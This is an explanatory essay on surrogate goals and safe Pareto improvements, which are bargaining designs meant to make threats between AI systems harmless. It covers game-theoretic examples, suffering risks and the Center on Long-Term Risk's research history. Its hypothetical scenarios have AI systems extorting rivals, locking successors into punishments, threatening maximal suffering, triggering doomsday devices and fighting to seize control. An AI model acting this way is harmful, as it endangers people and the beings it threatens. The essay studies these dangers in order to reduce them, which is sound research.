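# Surrogate Goals and Safe Pareto Improvements as a Research Priority

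## Threats between AI systems and the researchers who worry about them

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are two related proposals for how artificial agents should bargain, and both aim to make threats between AI systems harmless even when carried out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threateners target it instead of the things that matter; frustrating this goal does no harm. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. A small group of researchers has worked on these designs since 2016, especially at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation in London. CLR made them one of its two main agendas in 2025 and 2026.

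Whether surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements should be a research priority depends as much on people and money as on game theory. It depends first on how seriously one takes the danger they are meant to address, which is that one AI system threatens another with something terrible and then carries out the threat.

### Why anyone carries out a threat

A threat is an announcement that one will do something harmful, and against one's own interests, unless the target meets a demand. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives a simple example in which Bob tells Alice that he will kill her unless she hands over money. Executing the threat would be puzzling, because Bob gains nothing from the killing itself and both he and Alice end up worse off than if he had never threatened her. In the AI version, a system controls large financial resources and other systems try to extort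 them.

Standard game theory implies that a one-off threat of this kind should fail. Once Alice has refused, killing her would leave Bob worse off and bring him no money, so a rational Bob won't do it. Alice can foresee this, so she refuses. An early CLR agenda, published as a series of posts under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, describes several reasons this argument may not hold. Bob may face many targets over time and carry out one threat so that the others take him seriously. He may also not behave as the theory prescribes. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits even though they then get nothing, and AI systems that take instructions from humans, or that developers train among other agents, could do the same. Finally, Bob can commit himself in advance,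 so that he cannot back down or would be penalized for doing so.

That last route is the important one for AI. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to believe it will bind one's future conduct. People use contracts and reputations for this purpose, but both are imperfect. AI systems might do better. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for CLR's work, DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. He also counts a change to an AI's own values as a commitment.

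But credibility only explains why a target would take a threat seriously. If Alice believes Bob, she pays, and nobody dies. Bob carries out the threat only if there is a bargaining failure, in which the parties end up in conflict even though some deal existed that both would have preferred.

Political scientists have studied bargaining failure in war for decades. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that rational states would both prefer to fighting. For example, if two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, have even chances of winning a war, and would each lose 10 by fighting, then war is worth 40 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their strength and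 resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit credibly to uphold a deal that both prefer.

Extending the example shows how private information can lead to war. Suppose the second state is either ordinary, with an even chance of winning as before, or strong, with a 70% chance, and only it knows which. A strong state expects 60 from a war and rejects anything less, while an ordinary one accepts 40. The first state can offer 60, which avoids war and leaves it with 40. If it offers 40 instead, it keeps 60 when its opponent is ordinary, but a strong opponent goes to war, which is worth only 20 to the first state. Whenever the first state puts the chance of a strong opponent below one half, the low offer is better on average, even though it leads to war if the opponent is strong. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger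 offer makes war less likely but leaves the state with less. A strong state can't solve the problem by announcing its strength, since an ordinary one would make the same announcement. A target that thinks a threatener is bluffing is in much the same position as the first state.

It is unclear whether AI makes this problem better or worse. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, say that inefficiencies from private information are pervasive, but suggest that computer agents might overcome them by inspecting one another. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects information failures to be especially likely between AI and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. His argument applies to conflict between two AI systems only to the extent that they are as opaque to each other as they are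 to us.

The ability to make binding commitments could give AI systems a new reason to fight, whereas the states in Fearon's account fight because they lack that ability. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Some time passes between one AI doing this and the other verifying it. Each has a reason to go first, since a rival that sees a fixed demand for 60% before making its own choice does best to take the remaining 40%. So both may lock in the demand during the gap, and only then discover that they have jointly claimed 120% of the resource. Neither successor can back down. If their instructions also include a punishment for refusal, both carry it out. This can happen even if neither AI misjudged the other's strength.

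The obvious fix is for each AI to make its commitment conditional: demand 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni replies that this may fail because an AI known to retreat from incompatible demands encourages others to make them, and an AI that anticipates this may keep its commitment unconditional. Another fix is to commit to a particular split and punish only those who refuse it. The Effective Altruism Foundation sketches such a scheme but concedes that it fails when the two sides use different standards for a reasonable split or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently.

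The 60% case shows that capable agents can end up in a conflict neither wanted, but not how often this would happen. Two AIs that understand the danger have strong reason to shorten the gap, or to wait until they can verify each other before binding anyone, but we can only guess how much these precautions would help.

### From bargaining failure to suffering

The researchers behind surrogate goals worry most that a failed bargain between AI systems could cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. The risk of such suffering is called a suffering risk, or s-risk. Definitions vary slightly. *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*, a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an s-risk as a risk of severe involuntary suffering that exceeds all the suffering on Earth to date. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires several orders of magnitude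 more suffering than exists today, a standard that even factory farming doesn't meet. Suffering in such amounts would probably take a civilisation that spreads beyond Earth or runs enormous numbers of digital minds. DiGiovanni grants in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that it is philosophically controversial whether digital minds could suffer at all.

Baumann sorts these risks by how the suffering comes about. Some suffering could be incidental, a by-product of pursuing another goal. For example, a civilisation might run detailed research simulations in which the simulated creatures feel pain. Some could be natural, such as wild animals suffering on many planets without anyone's involvement, although Baumann considers this less worrying because nothing so far suggests that such life is common. The third category is agential suffering, which someone causes on purpose, for example out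 of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Baumann also puts threats in this category, and imagines each side in an escalating war threatening worst-case outcomes to make the other yield.

Unlike a sadist, someone who threatens to cause suffering for money doesn't want the suffering itself. DiGiovanni's guide makes the same point about AI systems, which may create terrible outcomes as a tactic when they fail to reach a compromise, even though none of them values harm for its own sake. Most goals an AI might have would leave it indifferent to suffering. Such an AI might cause suffering through carelessness and would not ordinarily cause it deliberately, but a bargaining dispute could give it a reason to.

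Threats could also give an AI system a reason to choose the worst harm available. If two harms are equally easy to carry out, the threatener will get a larger concession by threatening the one its target hates more, so it has an incentive to find out what the target hates most. Baumann applies this to an AI system that has learned human preferences in order to serve them. A rival that wants its resources might threaten the most effective violations of those preferences, such as killing people. If the target, or the people it acts for, cares most about preventing suffering, the most effective threat is to cause a great deal of it. A threatener looks for the worst outcome, which an accident would produce only by bad luck.

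I would not push this reasoning too far, and neither do its authors.

A very large threat takes a lot of resources to prepare, invites retaliation and may look like a bluff, so a threatener might settle for something smaller. Threateners also do best when the target gives in, so the harm occurs only where bargaining breaks down. DiGiovanni's guide acknowledges that direct empirical evidence for s-risks is lacking, and Baumann offers his scenarios as informed guesses that together might cover only a small fraction of the real risk. 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers with social impact, guesses that s-risks are very unlikely, much less likely than human extinction. The argument does support the conditional claim that if powerful AI systems come to threaten one another and bargaining fails, the results could be far worse than an accident of similar size.

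### The organisations

CLR, one of three organisations that recur in the history of these designs, looks for ways to reduce suffering in the long run and focuses on conflict between powerful AI systems. Its January 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), set out technical and governance work to avoid such conflict. Torges (2021) argued a year later, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, that catastrophic bargaining failure is a separate danger, and that aligning each system with its owners' wishes does not sufficiently address it.

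Tobias Baumann, who wrote the typology, founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a research centre, with Magnus Vinding. According to Sentientism, a website and podcast that interviewed Baumann, CRS works towards a future with less suffering for all sentient beings. Its interests extend well beyond AI bargaining, and it also recommends better norms of political debate and limits on the influence of leaders with malevolent personalities.

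The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and why they sometimes fail to. According to DiGiovanni's guide, reducing AI conflict is a focus of both the foundation and CLR. People can share that interest without giving suffering special moral weight, since a war between AI systems would be a disaster on almost any view.

### What it means to call research a priority

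Calling a line of research a priority means claiming that one more researcher or dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. People in this field usually judge such claims by scale, neglect and tractability.

Scale is the amount of harm at stake, weighted by its probability. For s-risks, the harm is enormous but the probability may be tiny, so estimates of scale depend heavily on guesses like those 80,000 Hours makes.

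In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. Such a small number is encouraging for a newcomer, because others are less likely to have taken the best opportunities. But DiGiovanni's guide cautions that people with different motives may already be doing useful work. Campaigners against political polarisation, for example, may reduce s-risks without having heard of them. Counting only self-described s-risk researchers would then make the problem look more neglected than it is.

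Tractability is the extent to which additional work would change the outcome. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only parts of the problem of controlling AI behaviour, which would make it easier than full alignment. He adds that those parts must be hard or obscure enough that nobody else would solve them anyway. This condition is demanding because AI developers, or the AI systems themselves, are more likely to solve easier problems without help from a few specialists.

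Whether an idea is sound is a separate question from whether it should be a research priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that virtually everyone would agree that involuntary suffering is, all else equal, something to avoid. That is a good reason to think that reducing s-risks is worthwhile, but not yet a reason to fund it ahead of work on pandemics or extinction, since they compete for limited money. Similarly, a proof that a surrogate goal deflects threats in a two-player game would not establish how often AI systems will face such threats or whether anyone will build the goal in. Even a sound design may be a poor use of the next researcher's time if future AI systems would invent it unaided. Work on an unproven design may be an excellent use of that time if a few years of cheap research could settle whether it prevents a catastrophe.

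## How the two designs work

Surrogate goals and SPIs change what happens when bargaining fails, so that a refused demand leads to an outcome nobody originally cared about. They do not try to prevent threats or failed bargains.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann set out the idea in 2017 and credits Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, with first suggesting it to him. In his example, Alice keeps her existing goals but, to guard against Bob's death threat, also comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Her original utility function, U, is a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for her, and V measures how much she minds the sphere. She now acts on U + V. If V has enough weight, Bob's best threat is to make the sphere. If she refuses his demand and he carries out that threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

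Alice's new goals have to count the sphere as a disaster, since otherwise Bob would have no reason to threaten her with it. She should therefore go on paying about as often as before. The benefit appears only when we judge the outcome by U. Baumann is clear that his trick doesn't stop extortion or prevent successful extortionists from gaining power. It addresses only the harm that threateners do when the target doesn't pay.

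This makes it very different from a policy of refusing all threats. A target that convinces everyone it will never give in leaves threateners with nothing to gain and loses nothing itself, which is better than any surrogate goal can offer. But a threatener may doubt the policy, or may have committed to carrying out its threat before learning of it, and then the target suffers the original harm in full. Baumann adds that refusal makes threateners worse off, so they might punish a target for adopting it in order to discourage others. They would aim the punishment at the target's original goal, because that is what the target cares about when it decides whether to adopt the policy. He still thinks refusal may be worth having, and suggests adopting the surrogate goal first so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate.

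Baumann doubts that people could change their own goals in this way. His closest human example, which he calls debatable, is the anger some people feel when others burn a flag or a holy book. That anger might stand in for concern about the country or the religion. AI systems are better candidates because developers could build in the extra goal from the start.

### What a surrogate goal has to get right

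One of Baumann's four conditions for a surrogate goal to work is that it should not interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of that exact size almost never occur, so Alice can normally ignore them, whereas an aversion to something common would distort much of what she does. In a more elegant version, Alice minds a sphere only if someone creates it to threaten her. This requires her to recognise threats, which Baumann considers quite difficult to distinguish from ordinary trade. For example, a supplier who says "pay more or I stop delivering" could be making a threat or offering a trade.

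The surrogate goal must also draw threats away from the original goal. If Alice chose preventing murder as her surrogate goal, a single death threat would target both. Even if the two goals had nothing in common, Bob could threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. He might do this even if Alice cared more about the sphere than about her life, because a threatener may want the largest threat available. Baumann's partial remedy is for Alice to treat larger spheres as worse, without limit. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

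Credibility is the third condition, because Bob chooses his threat according to what he believes about Alice. If she only pretended to dread the sphere and he saw through her, he would threaten her life. He would also threaten her life if she had really changed but he took it for a trick, though she would be no worse off than before, since she would still value survival and would respond to the threat as she would have before. It is easier for Alice to announce the change before she makes it, because once she dreads spheres she has every reason to hide it. Credibility may be less of a problem between AI systems, since a threatener might be able to simulate its target faithfully and see what the target cares about.

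A surrogate goal should also be threatener-neutral, meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less profitable. If it makes them less profitable, threateners have the same reason to punish it as they have to punish refusal. If it makes them more profitable, it helps extortionists. Alice's choice of spheres might already favour Bob, because death threats are illegal and threats to make spheres are not. A goal can also stop being neutral over time, for example if advances in mining make platinum cheap or industry uses up the supply. Baumann would therefore prefer a rule that selects a surrogate goal to suit the circumstances, so that it stays about as hard to attack as the original.

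This becomes more complicated when several people share a goal. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to Alice's life puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one relative's surrogate goal puts pressure only on that relative. This alone may lead Bob to go back to threatening Alice's life. To prevent this, the surrogate goals would have to overlap as much as the original goals do, and everyone would have to use the same scheme for choosing them. Baumann calls this a difficult coordination problem and notes that individuals might do better by departing from the scheme, for instance by picking a rare surrogate goal that few threateners would bother to target.

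A surrogate goal must therefore be about as easy to attack as the original, but no single attack should be able to damage both. The platinum sphere easily meets the second requirement but meets the first only by luck. Alice may also want to drop the new goal once she has it, or to protect it with another surrogate. Baumann says she must commit to keeping it but doesn't say how.

### A worked example

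An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on neutrality. A threatener demands something worth 20 to both itself and the target. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, which leaves the threatener 10 worse off and the target 100 worse off. The target concedes with probability 0.8 and otherwise refuses, perhaps because it mistakes a real threat for a bluff.

The target's expected loss is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36. The threatener's expected gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14. Refusals happen one time in five but account for 20 of the target's expected loss of 36.

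If the target adopts a surrogate goal, the threatener can make a surrogate threat against that goal, and executing it does no harm by the target's original standards. If the threatener again loses 10 by executing the threat and the target again concedes with probability 0.8, the threatener's expected gain is still 14. The target's expected loss falls to 0.8 × 20 = 16. This remaining loss comes from conceding, which the surrogate goal is not meant to prevent.

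The target's owners are tempted to stop conceding to surrogate threats because they know that carrying one out does them no real harm. But if the target concedes to surrogate threats only 20% of the time, the threatener's expected gain from them becomes 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, while the original threat is still worth 14. The threatener then returns to the original threat, and the target's expected loss is 36 again. The same happens even at a concession rate of 70%, because a surrogate threat is then worth 11, which is still a profit but less than 14.

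The target here needs a property that DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence, which means that it concedes to surrogate threats as often as to equally credible original threats that cost the threatener about the same to execute. If the costs were exactly equal, the threatener would have no reason to prefer the surrogate, so the target should respond to a surrogate threat as it would to an original threat that costs very slightly more to execute.

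If the threatener doubts that the target will concede as often as promised, the target can offer a larger discount. Suppose the threatener loses only 5 by executing a surrogate threat, and the target promises the same concession rate of 0.8. A threatener that expects a rate of only 0.77 still expects a payoff of 0.77 × 20 − 0.23 × 5 = 14.25, so it prefers the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni describes such a discount as compensation for the threatener's risk.

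But with the discount, the surrogate threat is worth 15 at the true rate of 0.8, while the original threat is worth 14. A threatener that had to spend 14.5 on preparations before it could threaten anyone would not have made the original threat, but it would make the surrogate one. A target that would have lost nothing now expects to lose 16. Concession equivalence at a steep discount thus conflicts with threatener-neutrality. A designer has to find a discount large enough to redirect existing threats but small enough not to attract many new ones.

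The target does not strictly need new preferences for this to work. As DiGiovanni points out, a policy of responding to certain harmless acts as if they were harmful would have the same effect. Only the target's response matters to the threatener.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. People normally need to know what would have happened otherwise to recognise one, and in bargaining they often don't know this.

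*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either dares or swerves. In the paper's version, if both dare, they crash and get −9 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each driver 3 on average and rule out the crash. But a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5 from daring, so they turn down the coin toss. If both are that confident, no agreement on a particular outcome looks good to both of them, even though they are about to crash. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, because a driver who lacks this confidence has a motive to feign it.

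Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, found a way around this obstacle. They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. The parliaments leave the choice to expert commissions, called representatives, because they trust the experts' judgment more than their own. They don't know what the experts will choose and don't try to assign probabilities to it. In a 2021 draft, Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first in each cell:

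| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, yield | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, yield | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better with an army than without one, whatever its neighbour chooses. In game theory terms, raising an army strictly dominates not raising one. So both countries arm, and if both demand the desert, they fight a war in which each loses 3.

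To make the improvement, both parliaments change their representatives' instructions. The representatives must raise no army, choose only between demanding and yielding, and treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side, although its real value is 1. They now face the same four payoffs as in the armed part of the original game. If they would have gone to war in that game, they now make rival unarmed demands, and each country gets 1. If one country would have yielded to the other, it still does.

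The representatives are made to dread an outcome that isn't bad because disarmament alone could harm a country. Suppose the parliaments only agreed to disarm. In the unarmed part of the table, demanding is better than yielding whatever the other side does, so both representatives would demand and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have got the desert unopposed, worth 2, would be worse off. The false −3 preserves the reason to yield, and so each side's bargaining position. Alice's dread of the sphere has the same function.

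In one equilibrium that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention, each side makes its demand a quarter of the time, so war breaks out with probability 1/16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. With the new instructions, it is 1. The improvement is called "safe" because the parliaments do at least as well however their representatives would have played, so they can accept the deal without knowing these figures.

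The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the representatives never choose strictly dominated actions and would play the same way if those actions were unavailable. The second is that they play structurally identical games alike, so a representative who would have made a demand with an army also makes it without one. Two games are structurally identical, or isomorphic, if we can match their actions so that each player's payoffs are the same apart from a change of scale. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions are consistent by imagining representatives who remove all dominated actions, look up the remaining game in a book that lists each structure once, and follow the instructions there.

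Oesterheld and Conitzer call the assumptions weak, which is probably right for people playing a single game on paper but less certain for AI systems. They say that the assumption about dominated actions becomes implausible if the representatives can make credible commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. Yet commitments are much of the reason to worry about conflict between AI systems, as in the case of the two successors that both demand 60%. The assumption about identical games leaves out labels and context, which people often use to coordinate. A commission might make bolder demands when it knows that no soldiers will die, even if told to score the clash at −3. Tests can show whether language models make the same distinction.

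The parliaments must also make their instructions conditional on each other, because Bobbesia would invade if Aliceland disarmed regardless. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose an instruction of the form "if the other side's instruction is the same as this one, play the harmless game; otherwise demand with an army". They prove that when players can write such instructions and read each other's, following any SPI can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. This requires each player's default prospects to be at least as good as the worst the others could force on it.

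Sometimes a commitment by one side is enough. In another example, two robots have to share a resource. One has an incentive to steal it, so the other guards it closely, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal, which makes the guarding unnecessary. But the robots also disagree about which of two projects to pursue, and changing the payoffs might change the outcome of that dispute. So the owner also adjusts what the first robot values until the dispute has the same structure as before. The second owner doesn't have to commit to anything, because its robot responds to what it observes. A surrogate goal likewise needs a commitment only from the target, since the threatener changes its threat out of self-interest.

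Sauerberg and Oesterheld later simplified the definition. In effect, they say that one game is an SPI on another if the two have the same structure once we remove the dominated actions, and every outcome of the new game is better than the matching outcome of the old one. Researchers have also found more ways to achieve SPIs. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises, including promises to disarm, whose breach others can detect by watching the game. In other variants, the players first play a harmless "token" game that determines what they do in the real one.

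### The general form

The definition in CLR's 2026 agenda covers all these cases and does not mention representatives. DiGiovanni starts from each agent's program, its complete plan for bargaining, including how it reacts to the programs of others. Let p be a list with one program for each agent, and let P be the set of lists the agents might actually be using. A transformation f replaces p with f(p). It is an SPI if, for every p in P, every agent does at least as well under f(p) as under p, judged by its original payoffs.

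In the desert example, each list in P corresponds to a way the representatives might play, and f replaces the armed game with the unarmed one. The guarantee is stronger when P includes more. Oesterheld and Conitzer's P covers only representatives who satisfy their two assumptions, so the guarantee does not cover a commission that grows bolder when the army stays home.

A surrogate goal fits the same form. Under f, the target adopts a concession-equivalent surrogate goal, and the threatener directs the threat at the surrogate whenever carrying it out would lose the threatener less than carrying out the original threat. The numbers from the worked example show the outcomes at different concession rates, ignoring the tiny difference in the threatener's losses that tips its choice.

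| Chance that the target concedes | Target's expected loss, original threat | Target's expected loss, surrogate threat | Threatener's expected gain, either threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.0 | 100 | 0 | −10 |

In every row, the target does no worse with the surrogate goal than without it, and the threatener does equally well either way. The target benefits most where it refuses most often. A well-informed threatener would not make the threat in the bottom row, but one that misjudged the target or committed itself too early might. The original threat does the most damage in these cases.

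DiGiovanni calls a surrogate goal only an approximate SPI. A surrogate threat must be slightly less burdensome to carry out, so the threatener can demand slightly more, and the target may give up slightly more as a result. If the difference in burden is small enough, this hardly matters compared with a loss of 100. Still, "safe" describes a surrogate goal a little less accurately than it describes the new instructions in the desert.

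### Simulated conflict

The agenda's other main example, simulated conflict, does not change the agents' goals. Agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but commit to accept the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a simple version in which two parties replace a war over territory with a lottery. Each party's chance of winning the territory is the same as its chance of winning the war would have been.

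Fearon's reasoning about war shows what this achieves. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, evenly matched states could each expect 40 from a war. A lottery at the same odds is worth 50 to each. If one state has a 70% chance of winning, the lottery is worth 70 to it instead of 60, and 30 to its opponent instead of 20. Each state gains 10 in both cases. They don't have to agree on a fair division beforehand, and the stronger state keeps the advantage its strength would have given it in a war.

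The lottery needs the right odds, though, and private information about strength, which was one of the reasons for fighting, can make those odds hard to set. A state that hides its weaknesses from its enemy might also hide them from whoever runs the simulation. A simulated war between AI systems would therefore have to use facts that neither side could falsify.

Some conflicts also serve their purpose only when the danger is real. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that in the usual story behind Chicken, the winner earns the admiration of friends by accepting a grave risk. Two drivers who arranged a harmless substitute would not earn it. Similarly, a simulation might be of little use to an AI system that fought partly to show future rivals how much it was willing to lose.

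Simulated conflict is a special case of what DiGiovanni and colleagues call renegotiation. Each agent submits its usual program with an added clause. When all the programs contain such a clause and the usual ones would lead to a bad outcome, each proposes a replacement that is better for everyone. The agents carry out the replacement if the proposals match; otherwise, the original outcome stands.

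DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values no matter what. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under their original programs, the second system sets off the device. With renegotiation, they make the same incompatible demands, but both then propose that each side try to seize control without doomsday devices. The two systems still fight for power, and one of them may lose everything. An SPI guarantees each party an outcome at least as good as the original one, so when the original outcome is terrible, the new one can still be bad.

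### What "safe" does not promise

The guarantee compares the outcome when everyone uses an SPI with the outcome the same original strategies would have produced without it. It holds after the fact, whatever those strategies were. DiGiovanni and colleagues treat as a separate question whether each agent would want to take part beforehand. An agent may decline, for example, because it fears that others will bargain harder against anyone known to accept a softer form of conflict.

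The guarantee also covers only the parties, by their own standards. If two AI systems are indifferent to suffering, an arrangement can be a safe Pareto improvement for both and do nothing for those who would suffer in their war. If at least one system acts for people who care about the victims, its payoffs, and therefore the guarantee, reflect that concern. Otherwise, any reduction in suffering is a side effect, though often a likely one because devastating wars also harm the parties.

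The safety requirement can rule out larger gains. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a game in which the representatives might settle on 4 for one player and nothing for the other, or the reverse, although an outcome worth 3 to each is available. If the two lopsided results are equally likely and nothing else can happen, each player expects 2 and would prefer the certain 3. But no SPI can replace the lopsided results with that outcome, because whoever would have received 4 must still receive 4. The parties can do better only by agreeing on probabilities, which SPIs were meant to make unnecessary.

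Finally, there may be several SPIs that favour different sides. Suppose the unarmed representatives had another way to demand the desert, and that if both used it, Aliceland would annex the territory peacefully. Aliceland would prefer an SPI built on that outcome and Bobbesia would prefer the original one, though both SPIs avoid the war. The countries then have to agree on an SPI, and if they fail, the original risk of war remains. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggest that a player can accept whatever SPI the other side proposes, provided no further safe improvement on it exists, because even the less favourable SPI avoids the war. This works as long as at least one side is willing to accept the other's proposal.

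DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't rely on goodwill. In one of their examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own owner's favourite, no meeting takes place and both owners get nothing. If they instead fall back to the third slot, each owner gets 1, the same as if their assistant had accepted the other owner's favourite. An assistant that agrees to this fallback therefore doesn't reward the other for insisting.

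They prove that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify, each agent will always be willing to renegotiate at least this far. They also prove that no better outcome is guaranteed. Moving from the third slot to either the first or the second would give one owner 2 more without making the other worse off. But each move benefits a different owner, and the assistants can still fail to agree on which owner that should be.

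## How much priority the designs received from 2016 to 2026

For most of the decade after 2016, a few researchers returned to surrogate goals and SPIs from time to time. CLR made SPIs one of its two main agendas only in the second half of 2025, and it has since put more new people into the other, which studies malicious character traits in language models. Neither the Center for Reducing Suffering nor the Cooperative AI Foundation appears to have given the designs comparable priority.

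### From an unpublished proposal to a journal article

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), but he did not publish the proposal. CLR's overview of the subject, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, credits Baumann with the name and with the first public post, in 2017. That post was a runner-up for the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for writing on how to make AI systems do what people intend. An older version of the overview also lists three follow-ups by Baumann, one from 2018 on the challenges of implementing surrogate goals and two from 2019 on uncertainty and private information.

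Baumann was hopeful but guarded about the idea. At the start of the 2018 post, which is collected on the *Threats* page of his website, he wrote that surrogate goals "might be one of the most promising approaches" to reducing the harm from threats. Most of the post concerns two obstacles to making them work. Other posts on the page cover how feasible various threats are, what shapes extortion scenarios and which research might help prevent them.

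Two better-known figures in AI safety also took an interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, arrived at something similar on his own. CLR wrote in its older overview that he had "independently proposed" the idea, but the current version has the weaker "independently considered". Surrogate goals also came up when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Christiano later contributed to CLR's 2026 agenda, although DiGiovanni notes in the acknowledgments that those who gave input do not necessarily endorse the strategy in full. The two men's interest is some evidence that the idea is not silly, but neither has made it a priority of his own.

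Surrogate goals entered CLR's official plans in January 2020, in Section 4.2 of Clifton's agenda. The agenda also covered international relations, behavioural economics, machine learning and decision theory, so the designs were only a small part of it. In 2021 Oesterheld and Conitzer presented a short version of their paper on the Aliceland and Bobbesia game at AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting agents, and a journal published the full version the next year. The paper brought the idea to an academic audience outside the small group of people worried about s-risks.

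The number of publications from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives a rough measure of how much work followed. CLR's *Research* page lists 139 items going back to 2009, most of them with a topic label. Twelve are labeled SPI, and seven of those date from before 2026, with at most two in any year and none in 2019 or 2023. Two of the seven are the whole of Clifton's agenda and the overview page, so only five are new research on the designs. The list omits some work, such as Baumann's two posts from 2019 and the papers that Sauerberg and Oesterheld wrote together, and the count gives a blog post the same weight as a journal article. But including the missing work would not make the designs a main line of research in those years. CLR published far more on decision theory, AI forecasting, the ethics of suffering and other aspects of conflict, including how to make AI systems less spiteful.

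According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, a funding shortfall made CLR's 2023 budget significantly smaller than its 2022 budget. A year with little work on SPIs may therefore reflect a drop in CLR's work overall.

### How CLR's plans changed in 2025

At the start of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to specialise in an area other than surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. Its *2025 Plans* assigned most of its research effort to experiments on language models, and CLR hoped to be known as a leader in one area by the end of the year. It was considering three: how models acquire personas, meaning lasting patterns of character and preference; how models behave in long interactions with one another, including negotiations; and how to get AI assistants to contribute to strategic research.

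SPIs were not among the candidates, probably because CLR wanted work that outsiders could readily understand and that would help it build connections at AI companies and government safety institutes. A branch of game theory with few experiments would have suited that purpose poorly. CLR did plan some conceptual work alongside the experiments, which it called "strategic readiness" and which meant working out when an attempt to reduce s-risks would help and when it might make things worse.

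The *Summer Update 2025* (2025) from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described progress on two new agendas, personas and strategic readiness, and did not mention SPIs. Three of the four summer fellows worked on personas and the fourth on strategic readiness. Mia Taylor, the interim research director, was about to leave, and CLR was still deciding its priorities with its board.

That December, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) presented SPIs as a main agenda. CLR now described its empirical agenda as studying undesirable personas and its conceptual agenda as getting AI systems to use SPIs to prevent catastrophic conflict. Its work on strategic readiness continued, mainly to support those two agendas. Staff had begun drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make the use of SPIs more likely. They had also studied when AI systems would fail to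 use SPIs by default, and when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them.

The change in late 2025 was less abrupt than these documents suggest, because it affected the priority of research that was already under way. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé had published their work on renegotiation in 2024, and CLR presented its 2025 work as building on a 2024 post. The December review also covers SPIs and "acausal safety" under one heading. Acausal safety aims to prevent serious mistakes in acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other's choices. CLR thought SPIs could help with this as well as with ordinary conflict.

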